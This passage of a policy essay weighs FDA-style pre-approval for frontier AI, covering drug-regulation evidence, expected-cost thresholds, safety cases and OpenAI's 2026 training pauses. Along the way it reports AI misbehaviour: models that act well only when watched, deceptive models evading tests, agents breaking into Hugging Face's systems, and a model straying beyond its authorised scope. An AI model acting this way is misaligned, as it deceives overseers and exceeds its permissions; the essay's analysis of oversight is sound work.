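Gieringer warns that the figures are rough. Drugs for high blood pressure, for example, were not widely used until a public education campaign years after their approval, so approving them earlier might not have saved many more lives. On the other hand, the figures leave out non-fatal illness and drugs that companies never developed because approval was too expensive. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated that without the 1962 law, companies would have introduced 41 new drugs a year instead of 16. But Gieringer points out that the number of new drugs began to fall before the law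 took effect, and that other countries had a similar decline.

The critics' best evidence that the extra delay achieved little comes from comparing countries. Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development*, compared the United States with Britain, where several valuable drugs had arrived earlier. A later comparison, cited in *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, found that safety problems led to the withdrawal of about 3 per cent of approved drugs in the United States and Spain, and about 4 per cent in Britain. But the same page reports that American approval times had fallen by the late 1990s and that the gap with Europe might be disappearing. Drug makers still had to prove safety and effectiveness, so at least some of the earlier delay had come from how the FDA ran its reviews rather than from the burden of proof.

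### Evidence that companies would not have produced

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes a benefit that Gieringer's comparison leaves out. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A company that wants to sell a drug must run trials and document the results, and the FDA publishes much of what it learns. Doctors and insurers can then refuse a drug that doesn't seem worth using. AI Now thinks AI developers need a similar incentive, because the public has little evidence about either the dangers or the benefits of their products.

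The delays may still have done harm, but this reply shows that a fair estimate of what approval achieves should include the value of better evidence, which helps people choose among the drugs that reach the market.

*Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* answers that medicine produces plenty of evidence without the FDA. Once a drug is on the market, doctors may prescribe it for uses the FDA has not approved. The antibiotic amoxicillin, for instance, became a standard treatment for stomach ulcers without FDA approval for that use. One study found that a leading drug reference book listed such uses an average of two and a half years before the FDA recognised them. But these drugs had already passed the FDA's safety review for their original purpose, so the example is a better argument against requiring proof of effectiveness than against requiring proof of safety.

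Required tests can also miss the danger. Gieringer notes that thalidomide caused no visible birth defects in 13 of 22 later animal experiments, and he thinks the FDA might well have approved it if reports of harm from Europe had not arrived first. The United States benefited from waiting because people in other countries were already taking the drug. An AI regulator could learn this way only if people elsewhere used a model first.

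Gieringer would replace mandatory approval with warnings, so that patients could decide which risks to take. This makes sense when a drug can harm only the person who takes it. But he accepts in a footnote that antibiotics might need stricter rules, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. Like antibiotics, frontier AI can harm people other than its user. A warning on a model would not protect the victims of someone who used it to attack a hospital's computers.

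AI Now itself doubts that drug approval is a good template for general-purpose models. A drug maker tests a product for a particular disease, but nobody can list everything people will do with a frontier model. AI Now therefore thinks FDA-style review would work best for particular applications, and it takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, add that the product to be regulated is hard to define, that AI risks may spread from one system to another, and that many companies may contribute to a finished system.

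### When to hold a model back

The drug figures cannot show how cautious an AI regulator should be, because the worst accident with a frontier model might be far larger than any drug disaster. But the regulator has to compare the same two errors. Suppose that a model is dangerous with probability *p*, that releasing a dangerous model causes a loss *L*, and that holding back a safe one loses a benefit *B*. The expected cost of releasing the model is *pL*, and the expected cost of holding it back is (1 − *p*)*B*. The regulator should hold it back if

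*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*,

which is the same as saying that *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *L*).

In an invented case, *B* is $10 billion and *L* is $990 billion, so the threshold is 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. If the probability of danger is 2 per cent, the expected cost is $19.8 billion (0.02 × 990) for releasing the model and $9.8 billion (0.98 × 10) for holding it back. The regulator should hold the model back, even though it is 98 per cent likely to be safe.

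Testing can have a lower expected cost than either choice. Suppose a test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly stops 10 per cent of safe ones. The expected cost of missing a dangerous model is $3.96 billion (0.02 × 0.2 × 990), and the expected cost of stopping a safe one is $0.98 billion (0.98 × 0.1 × 10). The total of $4.94 billion is $4.86 billion less than the cost of holding every such model back, so the test is worth running if the delay it causes costs less than $4.86 billion.

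If a safe model yields its $10 billion evenly over a useful life of one year, each month of testing costs about $0.74 billion in expectation, counting only the safe models that pass. The test would be worth running if it took less than about six and a half months.

The best choice depends on the probability of danger. The table shows the expected cost of each option in billions of dollars, excluding the cost of delay.

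| Probability of danger | Release | Hold back | Test, and release if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 9.99 | 1.20 |
| 2% | 19.80 | 9.80 | 4.94 |
| 10% | 99.00 | 9.00 | 20.70 |

If a model has a 0.1 per cent probability of being dangerous before testing, the test would stop so many safe models for each dangerous one that the regulator should allow the release without testing. If that probability is 10 per cent, a model that passes still has a 2.4 per cent probability of being dangerous, which is above the 1 per cent threshold, so the regulator should hold it back whatever the test result. Testing is the best option only when the initial probability is between about 0.13 and 4.3 per cent.

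The calculation depends on *p* and *L*, and nobody knows either for a frontier model. If *L* were ten times as large, the threshold would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, so people who agree about the probability of danger could still disagree about whether to release the model. The rule also gives a dollar lost in a catastrophe the same weight as any other dollar, and someone who wants extra protection against the worst outcomes would reject that.

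It also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. A developer and its customers might collect most of the $10 billion, while people who never used the model suffer most of the $990 billion. *B* covers only the model under review, not the future models that companies might abandon because they expect a refusal.

A regulator usually has choices besides release and refusal. The 2026 essay accepts that people who defend computer networks might reasonably get early access to powerful models. They could then fix weaknesses while everyone else waited, which would preserve part of the benefit and reduce the risk. A refusal can also be reversed later, which gives it some option value.

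### Where precaution and innovation agree

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, the economist Kim Kaivanto uses a similar calculation to argue that the weak versions of these supposedly opposite principles are compatible. Under the innovation principle, which a European industry group has promoted since 2013, European Union institutions should fully assess and address the effect of their proposals on innovation. A government that follows both principles has to count the harm done by allowing a harmful technology and the benefits lost by blocking a useful one.

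Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, which shows how to choose the cut-off for an imperfect test when one kind of error is worse than the other. The choice depends on the ratio of the expected loss from wrongly blocking the technology to the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. In the invented case above, this ratio is 9.8/19.8, or about 0.5. If the available tests were no better than chance, the government should block the technology when the ratio was below 1 and allow it when it was above 1.

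Better tests create a middle range in which the government should wait for the evidence. Outside that range, one error is so much worse than the other that no likely test result should change the decision. The weak precautionary principle supports blocking the technology without further delay if wrongly allowing it is the worse error, and the weak innovation principle supports allowing it if wrongly blocking it is worse. In the table, testing is worthwhile at 2 per cent but not at 0.1 or 10 per cent.

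The agreement depends on both sides accepting trade-offs. Someone who thinks no benefit can justify a risk to nature, or that no speculative danger can justify a limit on innovation, will reject the calculation. Kaivanto attributes the second view to a 2019 paper by Daniel Castro and a colleague, and calls its version of the innovation principle a mirror image of the strictest form of precaution.

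Even people who accept the method may disagree about the numbers. Kaivanto points out that if the public stops trusting the tests, each group will rely on its own view of the costs, and opinion will polarise. The weak principles also do not assign the burden of proof, so they provide no rule for cases where the evidence is too poor for a comparison.

Regulatory sandboxes put the idea into practice by letting a company try a new product on a limited scale, usually for about six months, while a regulator watches. The limits reduce the possible damage, so both sides can learn before making a final decision. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes suit particular applications of AI but not the general-purpose models behind them. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* is also cautious, saying that governments can overcome the tension between the two principles at least to some extent.

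### How slow would review be?

Castro now makes a more practical case against approval in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), a May essay for the Center for Data Innovation. Castro notes that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft, while AI developers often measure their development cycles in months. Another 2026 essay says that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to FDA registration, while AI models often come and go in 10 to 15 months.

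If AI review took that long, a model would be obsolete before anyone could use it. But the drug figure includes years of research as well as the wait for FDA approval. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* reports that between 1996 and 1998, drugs spent an average of 5.9 years in the stage that includes human trials and then 1.4 years awaiting approval. Before the 1962 law, the two stages together took seven months. How long approval takes therefore depends mainly on how much evidence the law requires and how efficiently the regulator works.

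Castro's own alternative suggests that testing can keep up with AI development. He wants Congress to give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, and says that most major developers have already taken part in voluntary testing. He objects to making developers wait for the government's permission to release a model. A short legal deadline, with a default outcome if the regulator missed it, would limit that wait.

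Frequent updates are a harder problem. In *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (Federalist Society, 2023), Thierer and Chilson observe that developers change AI systems every week or even every day, so an audit could be out of date before auditors finished it. Requiring approval for every change would be unworkable, but requiring it only once would let a developer win approval and then make the model more dangerous. Legislators would have to define which changes were large enough to need a new review, a question that rarely arises for a drug with a fixed chemical formula.

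### The advantage to large companies

Thierer and Chilson also expect an AI agency to end up serving the companies it regulates, because leading developers would help design the rules and could use them to raise their rivals' costs. They mention a Senate hearing in May 2023 at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported a licensing system. The 2026 essay argues that large companies can afford lawyers and delays, whereas start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot.

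AI Now largely agrees with the critics about drugs. It calls the FDA a clear example of regulatory hurdles reducing competition, and warns that the fees companies pay for review give them influence over the agency. The history of drugs for rare diseases also supports the critics. Testing costs about the same whether a drug has a thousand possible users or a million, so companies neglected drugs with few customers until Congress offered tax relief and exclusive rights in 1983. An approval requirement for AI could discourage small developers for the same reason.

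The usual answer to the burden of approval on start-ups is to exempt them. Exempting companies by size would be risky, since a small company's model could be as dangerous as a large one's. Exempting less capable models fits the purpose better, and would spare most start-ups because frontier models are very expensive to train. But a start-up would then face the cost of approval just as it was becoming a serious competitor to the leading companies. The government could reduce this disadvantage by paying for the tests or charging fees in proportion to revenue.

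Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* raises a different problem with size limits. Many developers use freely available models that are less powerful than the leading ones but good enough for many purposes. Customers could choose an unlicensed competitor that uses these models, so licensing would give large companies less of an advantage. Licensing would also achieve less if the less powerful models became dangerous.

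### Development abroad

Castro expects other countries to keep building frontier models whatever the United States does. Some foreign developers will publish their models' weights online, where criminals can download them. American companies would then pay for compliance without making the world much safer. Thierer and Chilson add that developers might move to countries with lighter rules.

The experience with drugs only partly supports this argument. Companies often launched drugs in Europe before the United States, as one would expect if strict review drives activity abroad. But the FDA's rules apply to every drug sold in the United States, so companies that sell there can't avoid them by moving. Sachs also observes that the American drug industry became the most innovative in the world, which suggests that a valuable market can keep companies interested despite strict review. A rule about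 releasing AI models to American customers would likewise apply wherever the developer was based, but a rule about training them would be easier to avoid, because a developer could train a model abroad and sell access to it in the United States.

If the regulator holds back a model, there is some probability *r* that a foreign rival will release an equivalent one with the same dangers. Holding the model back then prevents only (1 − *r*) of the expected loss. Under the break-even rule, with the earlier figures, this is worth giving up $9.8 billion only if *r* is below about 50 per cent, and Castro's objection succeeds above that level.

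But an equivalent foreign model would also provide many of the same benefits. If American doctors could use it to find new treatments, their patients would lose very little when the American model was held back. In the extreme case, the foreign model would provide the same share of the benefits as of the dangers, so both sides of the comparison would shrink by the same proportion and the 1 per cent threshold would not change. Foreign competition therefore weakens the case for caution only to the extent that the United States would lose something a foreign model could not replace, such as its companies' profits or a military lead. The availability of a rival model strengthens the argument that caution is futile but weakens the argument that patients will die waiting for a treatment.

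## Whether a duty to prove safety amounts to a ban

Estimates of the losses from a delay assume that approval eventually comes. Some critics doubt that it would, arguing that nobody knows how to prove a frontier model is safe, so a law requiring proof would stop developers altogether.

### The argument and its dilemma

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The rule bars a frontier model until its developer shows that the model meets some standard of safety, S.
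2. No developer can now show that a frontier model meets S.
3. Nothing in the rule makes it possible to meet S.
4. The rule is therefore a ban on frontier models.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that the rule would stop every frontier model today. Premise 3 is too weak to show that the stop would last, because researchers might work out how to meet S without any help from the rule. If they have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding each year, the ban would last two years on average; at 5 per cent, it would last twenty. The rule might also improve the odds by giving companies a reason to pay for the research, as drug approval does. The argument therefore proves at most a ban of unknown length, and only if premise 2 is true.

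An early version of the argument appeared in replies to *Reframing the burden of proof* (Akash, 2023), a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Akash objected to the assumption, behind some work on evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities), that a developer could go ahead if the testers found no evidence of danger. Akash wanted developers to supply evidence of safety and a government body to review it, as the FDA does for drugs. Akash admitted that nobody yet had concrete answers about what evidence would be enough, and recommended erring on the side of caution until somebody did.

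One commenter replied that anyone who thinks AI development should be banned ought to say so. When Akash asked what the proposal had to do with a ban, the commenter explained that a ban was the most obvious reading of a duty to show safety beyond a reasonable doubt, because nobody knew what such a proof would look like. Enforcing the duty literally would stop all AI development, while enforcing it loosely would let development continue under a requirement that might have little to do with safety. A developer might have to submit a six-thousand-page "proof" to some bureau, which only companies with compliance departments could manage, or prove something narrow, such as that its model would never output a racial slur.

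Another commenter suggested talking about a "burden of evidence" instead, and expected that in practice a developer would report how much effort it had put into red-teaming (deliberately trying to make the model misbehave) and say that it had found no problems. Any developer with enough staff could meet that standard, but it is close to the practice Akash had objected to, except that the developer looks for the problems.

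A third critic worried that testing a capable model for deception could be harder than training an honest model in the first place, because the model may be trying to avoid detection. If the law equated safety with passing behavioural tests, developers might put little effort into making models honest. Akash replied that regulators should also accept evidence about how the developer had trained the model.

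The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, a standard that has a real bearing on safety and is hard to meet, but that some developers could meet. The first commenter came close to allowing for this, saying that the duty would make sense if people already knew that some types of model were safe. Whether such a standard exists depends on what S requires.

### Affirmative safety

The main proposals require less than proof that a model will never do serious harm, a demand Wildavsky called "trial without error". If S were such proof, premise 2 would obviously be true, but no drug or aircraft could meet that standard either.

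*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators choose categories of risk and set an acceptable level for each. Developers would then have to show that they were keeping each risk below its level. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and for AI systems escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The paper gives no period for these limits, so a regulator would still have to decide whether they applied to a year or to a model's whole life.

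Testing alone could not establish figures like these. If a tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. A developer could run that many prompts, but the limit applies to the chance of a disaster from everything people do with the model, and nobody can release a model 300,000 times. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 prompts, a million dangerous requests would produce about ten failures.

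Nuclear engineers have a similar problem. As Wasil and colleagues note, a reactor's designers must show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years, and no reactor has run that long. Engineers estimate the frequency by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. AI developers cannot yet break a model down into parts whose failure rates they know.

The paper therefore lists several kinds of evidence that regulators could ask for, including evidence about behaviour. In a "sandwiching" experiment, for example, a novice gives a model feedback while it learns a task, and an expert then checks whether the model learned the task or only learned to produce answers that the novice would believe. This imitates a future in which people have to supervise systems that know more than they do. The paper acknowledges that current models are highly vulnerable to adversarial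 attacks, so good behaviour in ordinary tests may not last when someone tries to break the safeguards.

Developers could also offer evidence about a model's internal workings. Suppose one model follows instructions because developers trained it to, and another follows them only when it infers that somebody is watching. If the two give identical answers in a test, a developer can tell them apart only by looking inside. The paper suggests testing a developer's tools on a hundred models, of which an unknown number are deceptive. But it says that such research had not yet produced a finding that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. Work on formal proofs about what a model "believes" was at a very early stage and not ready to use.

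A more ambitious approach would be to design AI systems with mathematical guarantees from the start. Researchers were investigating this, but the paper presents it only as a possible discovery. The organisational evidence the paper calls for is much easier to supply. It includes protection of model weights against theft, emergency plans, possibly with a "kill switch", and inspections of safety culture like those the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out at nuclear plants.

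By the paper's account, a developer in 2024 could have supplied some of the evidence but could not have shown that a dangerous model met a limit of 1 in 100,000. This supports premise 2 for the strictest limits. Wasil and colleagues were not necessarily proposing a ban, though, because they call their thresholds illustrative and leave the real ones to regulators. A regulator could choose a limit that developers could meet, but would then have to explain why a higher risk of catastrophe was acceptable.

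### Approval in stages

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a full approval process for frontier models, based mostly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. It notes that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, despite more than ten million flights a year.

The process would apply to any model whose planned training used more than a set amount of computing power. Before training, the developer would need the regulator's authorisation. To get it, the developer would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities would grow, and let the regulator verify the agreed safety and security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments. If the results satisfied the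 regulator, it would issue a "deployment card" stating how the developer could release the model and what safeguards it had to maintain.

This design avoids part of the objection that a duty to prove safety amounts to a ban. Before training, the developer has to present only plans and precautions, which a careful developer could do today. The requirements for release come later, when the regulator and the developer know more about the model.

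But the hardest work, writing a complete list of requirements and creating reliable experiments to test them, has not been done. *Certified Safe* counts both tasks among five main obstacles. It urges policymakers to start specifying when a model is ready for release, and researchers to improve their tests, so that approval can work in the future. A government that adopted the process before this work was done would face the LessWrong dilemma. The regulator could refuse every model because no list of requirements was good enough, or approve models using a list that left out important dangers.

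*Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, by the legal research group LawAI, describes more recent proposals for private certification. The state would decide what safety outcomes it wants and license independent organisations to certify developers. These organisations would compete for developers' business. LawAI objects that letting developers choose their own auditors creates a conflict of interest, and would prefer compulsory liability insurance. Competition between certifiers makes lax certification more likely, because a certifier that is easy to satisfy will attract customers.

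### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to industries such as energy and transport, where companies had traditionally assured safety by following design rules. After accidents in the 1960s, 70s and 80s, critics argued that the rules did not encourage companies to think about the safety of the whole system. Under the newer approach, a developer has to explain why its evidence shows the system is safe enough, and reviewers assume it is unsafe until the explanation convinces them.

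A safety case has four parts: the scope (the system and the conditions in which people will use it), the objectives (what "safe enough" means), the arguments that the system meets those objectives, and the evidence for the arguments. In an example by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.

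To try to meet this objective, their example uses an "inability argument", which is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. Experts first identify the abilities a model would need to do serious harm. The developer then tests whether the model has any of them, leaving a margin for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software. Once the improvements exceed the margin, the developer has to write a new safety case. The example shows how a developer could argue for safety without understanding everything inside the model, though Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be good enough even for current models.

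Premise 2 is false where the inability argument works. That argument probably worked for many models in 2024, but it gets weaker as models improve. For models with much more dangerous abilities, a developer would have to argue that its safeguards are effective or that the model will not use those abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to give reliable assurance of this kind. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible for the models that a proof-of-safety rule is meant for.

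In cybersecurity, at least, frontier models may already have reached this point. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its Mythos model to the public for the time being, because tests had shown that the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software across the digital economy. It gave a small group of companies access so that they could improve their defences. The developer of such a model cannot argue that it is unable to do harm, but can still argue for a narrower release. Under an approval rule, a regulator might reject a safety case for public release but accept one for supervised use by a few companies.

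Safety cases have critics in other industries too. Buhl and colleagues report the complaint that safety cases create a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Two years later, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still called the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent".

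Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, agrees in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that developers should have the burden of proof, but expects them to write bad safety cases. A researcher whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons to believe it, and will be under pressure to make the company look good. Redwood would prefer a published report that sets out the strongest evidence for and against danger, including incidents and broken commitments, with comments from independent experts. A developer can produce such a report however dangerous its model is, so a duty to publish one could not amount to a ban.

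### Can anyone certify a general-purpose model?

Some critics see a more basic problem than immature methods. Two papers from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, make this case. One, *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), argues that regulators designed their methods of managing risk for an older kind of AI, which analysed large data sets, and that these methods do not suit generative models such as ChatGPT. It recommends rules for specific applications instead.

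An application has a definite purpose, so a regulator can ask, for example, whether a program that reads X-rays misses too many tumours. Rules for applications work less well against deliberate misuse, because someone who asks a general-purpose model for help with a cyberattack isn't using an application that any agency has reviewed.

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that certification would fail because a language model's risks are harder to measure than a drug's. He says a drug's risks are limited and measurable because its chemical properties are fixed, whereas a model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters and an almost endless range of inputs, and its dangers include "unknown unknowns". He notes that developers with full access to their models have not managed to eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.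 He doubts that a government programme could do better, and says certification would provide "at most a false sense of security".

The hallucination example shows that developers cannot make a model free of errors, but a certificate need not guarantee that, any more than FDA approval does. A regulator could allow a model that sometimes invents a quotation and refuse one that helps people make weapons. Lyons also accepts that certification can reduce some risks. His point about unknown dangers is stronger, because developers cannot test for a danger that nobody has thought of. But it applies to any system that is new and complicated enough, and a regulator could respond by approving a limited release first.

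Lyons also praises Anthropic for finding the danger of Mythos in its own tests and acting on it without a government order. If internal tests can identify a model too dangerous to release, a law could require every developer to run them and hold back any model that fails. But such tests are better at revealing danger than at proving safety, since a model that passes may have dangers the testers missed. They are therefore a better basis for a rule that blocks a model when someone finds a serious danger than for one that blocks every model until someone rules out serious danger.

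The physicist Koonin is less categorical in *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a paper for the Hoover Institution. He writes that requiring a model to pass formal safety tests before release is "unlikely to be effective" because the risks are so broad, people can use models in so many ways, and the technology changes so fast. He is predicting that tests would let dangerous models through or fail to cover what matters, not that no model could pass them. A rule that every model passes would be useless, but it would not be a ban.

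Koonin proposes that developers keep detailed records of their models' abilities, test results and accidents, and give a government body confidential access to them. He adds in a footnote that even a requirement to keep records can turn into "compliance theater". He thinks people's poor understanding of AI systems is probably temporary, and he wants public funding for interpretability research, which studies how models work internally. If that research succeeds, premise 2 may become false for models that nobody can certify today.

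### What OpenAI did in 2026

Until 2026 this debate was mostly hypothetical, because no frontier developer had to prove anything before continuing. That year OpenAI began to impose such requirements on itself, and some of its models passed while others had to wait.

The first case counts partly against requiring proof in advance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model, built for long tasks and used by some employees, that failed in ways the company's existing tests had not detected. OpenAI suspended access, used the failures to design new tests and better monitoring, and then restored access for limited use. The earlier tests had wrongly cleared the model, but OpenAI learned what to test for only by letting people use it. A rule requiring full proof of safety before any use would have prevented both the failures and that discovery.

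In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, until it had more evidence that the model would behave as intended, and restarted that run on 28 August. The new security measures had caused significant costs and delays, and the monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

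In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* turned this practice into a general position, stating that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI was therefore asking for a document that a developer can write now, and hoping it would become more convincing over time.

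A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure in more detail. After the team responsible for a training run has written its case, someone from another team looks for holes in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the first team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The dissenting report partly addresses Redwood's worry about one-sided arguments, but everyone who writes or approves the case still works for the company.

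OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that slowing down did not mean stopping, that progress would remain rapid and that safety cases were worth the cost, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The company nevertheless held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, confirmed that the company had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. By then, OpenAI required a safety review before employees could use a research model, and another before release to customers. GPT-6 Astra had reached customers in September.

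These events show that a developer can run a process that delays some models and approves others. They are weak evidence that the models OpenAI released were safe, because the company wrote the standard, collected and judged the evidence, and had a commercial reason to approve the models. A government might set a standard that the released models would also have failed.

OpenAI stopped in July, August and September after something had gone wrong or a test had gone badly. None of these cases clearly shows a developer halting a model only because it could not prove safety. This fits Redwood's prediction that a failure to demonstrate safety would not be compelling enough to trigger strong action, and that evidence of danger would be more compelling. A legal burden of proof would make the most difference where a developer had found no sign of danger but had no good argument for safety either.

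### When a gate is a ban

A ban stops developers no matter what they do, whereas the result of an approval process depends on the model and the evidence. In another discussion of the burden of proof, an online commenter suggested a similar distinction. Calling for a pause is like asking developers to prove that AI in general can be safe, in the commenter's view, while drug-style approval requires them to show that a particular system is safe.

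By this test, a rule that approved GPT-6 Astra and refused GPT-6.1 Astra would not be a ban. The developer could retrain the refused model, add safeguards or ask for permission to release it to fewer people. The refusal might still be a mistake, and the delay could do a lot of harm, but these are objections to a wrong decision about one model rather than to a prohibition.

The number of models approved does not by itself show whether a proof-of-safety rule amounts to a ban. Suppose a regulator approves nineteen of twenty applications and refuses the most capable model. If it also refuses every model above that level because nobody knows how to make such a model safe, the rule caps capability. Developers can still get less capable models approved, but frontier models are banned until researchers learn how to make them safe.

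Developers have begun to propose ceilings of this kind themselves. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also from November 2026, argues that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be monitorability, meaning how reliably people can detect a model's mistakes or unsafe behaviour. OpenAI does not say where the threshold should be or how much monitorability would be enough, and it accepts that applying the standard will take some judgement. Developers can at least measure and improve monitorability, so one that failed at first would know what to work on.

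Whether a proposal amounts to a ban therefore depends on details that its text should supply. A legislator could ask the sponsors whether any existing model would pass, and what a developer could do if its model failed. If the sponsors can name a model that would pass and describe the evidence its developer would submit, premise 2 is false for their proposal. If they cannot, the legislator should assume that the proposal would stop frontier development for an unknown time.

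### If nobody can show safety

Some supporters of a proof-of-safety rule accept that it might stop every developer, and think this would be the right result. They argue that a developer with no good reason to believe its model will not cause a catastrophe should not go ahead, even if its competitors are in the same position. Redwood Research makes a political version of this argument. Evidence about powerful AI will be sparse, and companies can hide unfavorable evidence or avoid looking for it. The public might then hear that "there's no compelling evidence for risks" and take this as permission to continue. If companies bear the burden of proof, the public hears instead that they cannot argue for safety, which sounds like a reason to pause.

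Even OpenAI, a leading developer, accepts the principle in an extreme case. It writes that it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its own future.

The LessWrong commenter answered that people who want a stop should argue for one openly. Legislators who vote for a testing requirement may expect a few months' delay. If the drafters privately believe that no model can pass, the legislators are voting for an effective ban, with much greater consequences, without having debated it. Anyone openly proposing a moratorium would have to say how long it would last, what would end it, and how the government would deal with developers abroad, all of which a licensing bill can leave out.

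It is fair to ask supporters of a proof-of-safety rule to call it a ban if they are confident that nobody can meet the standard. Many supporters don't have that confidence. They may believe that some developers could meet the standard within a year or two, and that development should wait if this turns out to be wrong. These supporters aren't disguising a ban, but they should say in advance that a long stop is possible and explain why it would be justified.

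## Replies from catastrophic and irreversible AI harm

Supporters of strong precaution answer both Thierer and Sunstein with a more general form of Bostrom's objection, that trial and error works only if people survive the error and can correct it. A principle limited to unrecoverable disasters would also avoid most of Sunstein's paralysis argument, because it would not apply to most activities or regulations.

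Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) develop a principle of this kind in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They agree with Thierer that progress has come from tinkering, and they list the internet, his favourite example, among the systems that people built through small changes tested in use. But they think this works only while mistakes stay bounded, because "local failure serves as information for improvement" and global failure does not.

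They give a similar reply to the complaint that a cautious person could never cross a road. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but the mistake does not spread, and other people may become more careful. Druzin and colleagues make the same point about AI, arguing that people who lost control of a very powerful system with harmful goals would be "powerless to correct" their blunder. This answers Thierer only if frontier models could do harm on that scale.

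### How a small chance of ruin adds up

In the mathematics of gambling and insurance, ruin is a loss from which a gambler or insurer cannot recover. Taleb and colleagues apply the idea to whole societies. They would forbid any action that might ruin a society unless its proponents can show with near-certainty that it is safe.

Their main argument is that small chances of ruin accumulate. If each year carries an independent chance *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving one century is about 37 per cent, and of surviving two, 13 per cent. Cutting the annual risk to 0.1 per cent raises the chance of surviving a century to 90 per cent, but the chance of surviving a thousand years is still about 37 per cent. Taleb and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

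The calculation depends on the risk staying the same every year. If it were 1 per cent in the first year and halved every year after that, the chance of ruin would never exceed about 2 per cent. Someone might therefore accept a single small risk to reach a safer world. Taleb and colleagues answer that whoever finds one such risk reasonable will find the next one reasonable too.

It is fair to worry that small risks from frontier AI will add up, because several companies keep building more capable models. Twenty releases a year, each with a 1-in-2,000 chance of ruin, would carry a combined risk of about 1 per cent a year. A regulator who judged each model separately might approve all twenty. A limit on catastrophic risk therefore has to cover the whole industry over a period of time, as well as each model.

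Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is an infinite loss because it lasts for ever, so any chance of it, however small, outweighs any finite benefit. This argument is too strong, because it makes a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin as bad as a one-in-two chance. A regulator could not choose between two options that both carry some chance of ruin, which would bring back the paralysis Sunstein described.

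They avoid this problem by treating some risks as practically zero. The earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, so people need not worry that scratching their noses will end all life. New technologies have no such record, but neither does the alternative to AI, a crowded world with nuclear weapons and fast air travel. It makes more sense to compare the chances of survival under each option than to treat one of them as infinitely bad.

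### Harm that can spread

The principle in the 2014 paper applies only where harm can spread through a whole system and the largest events account for most of the total. Losses from pandemics and financial crises are distributed more like wealth, where one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined, than like human weight, where no adult weighs as much as ten average adults. The more closely people and markets are connected, the more likely a single shock is to cause most of the damage.

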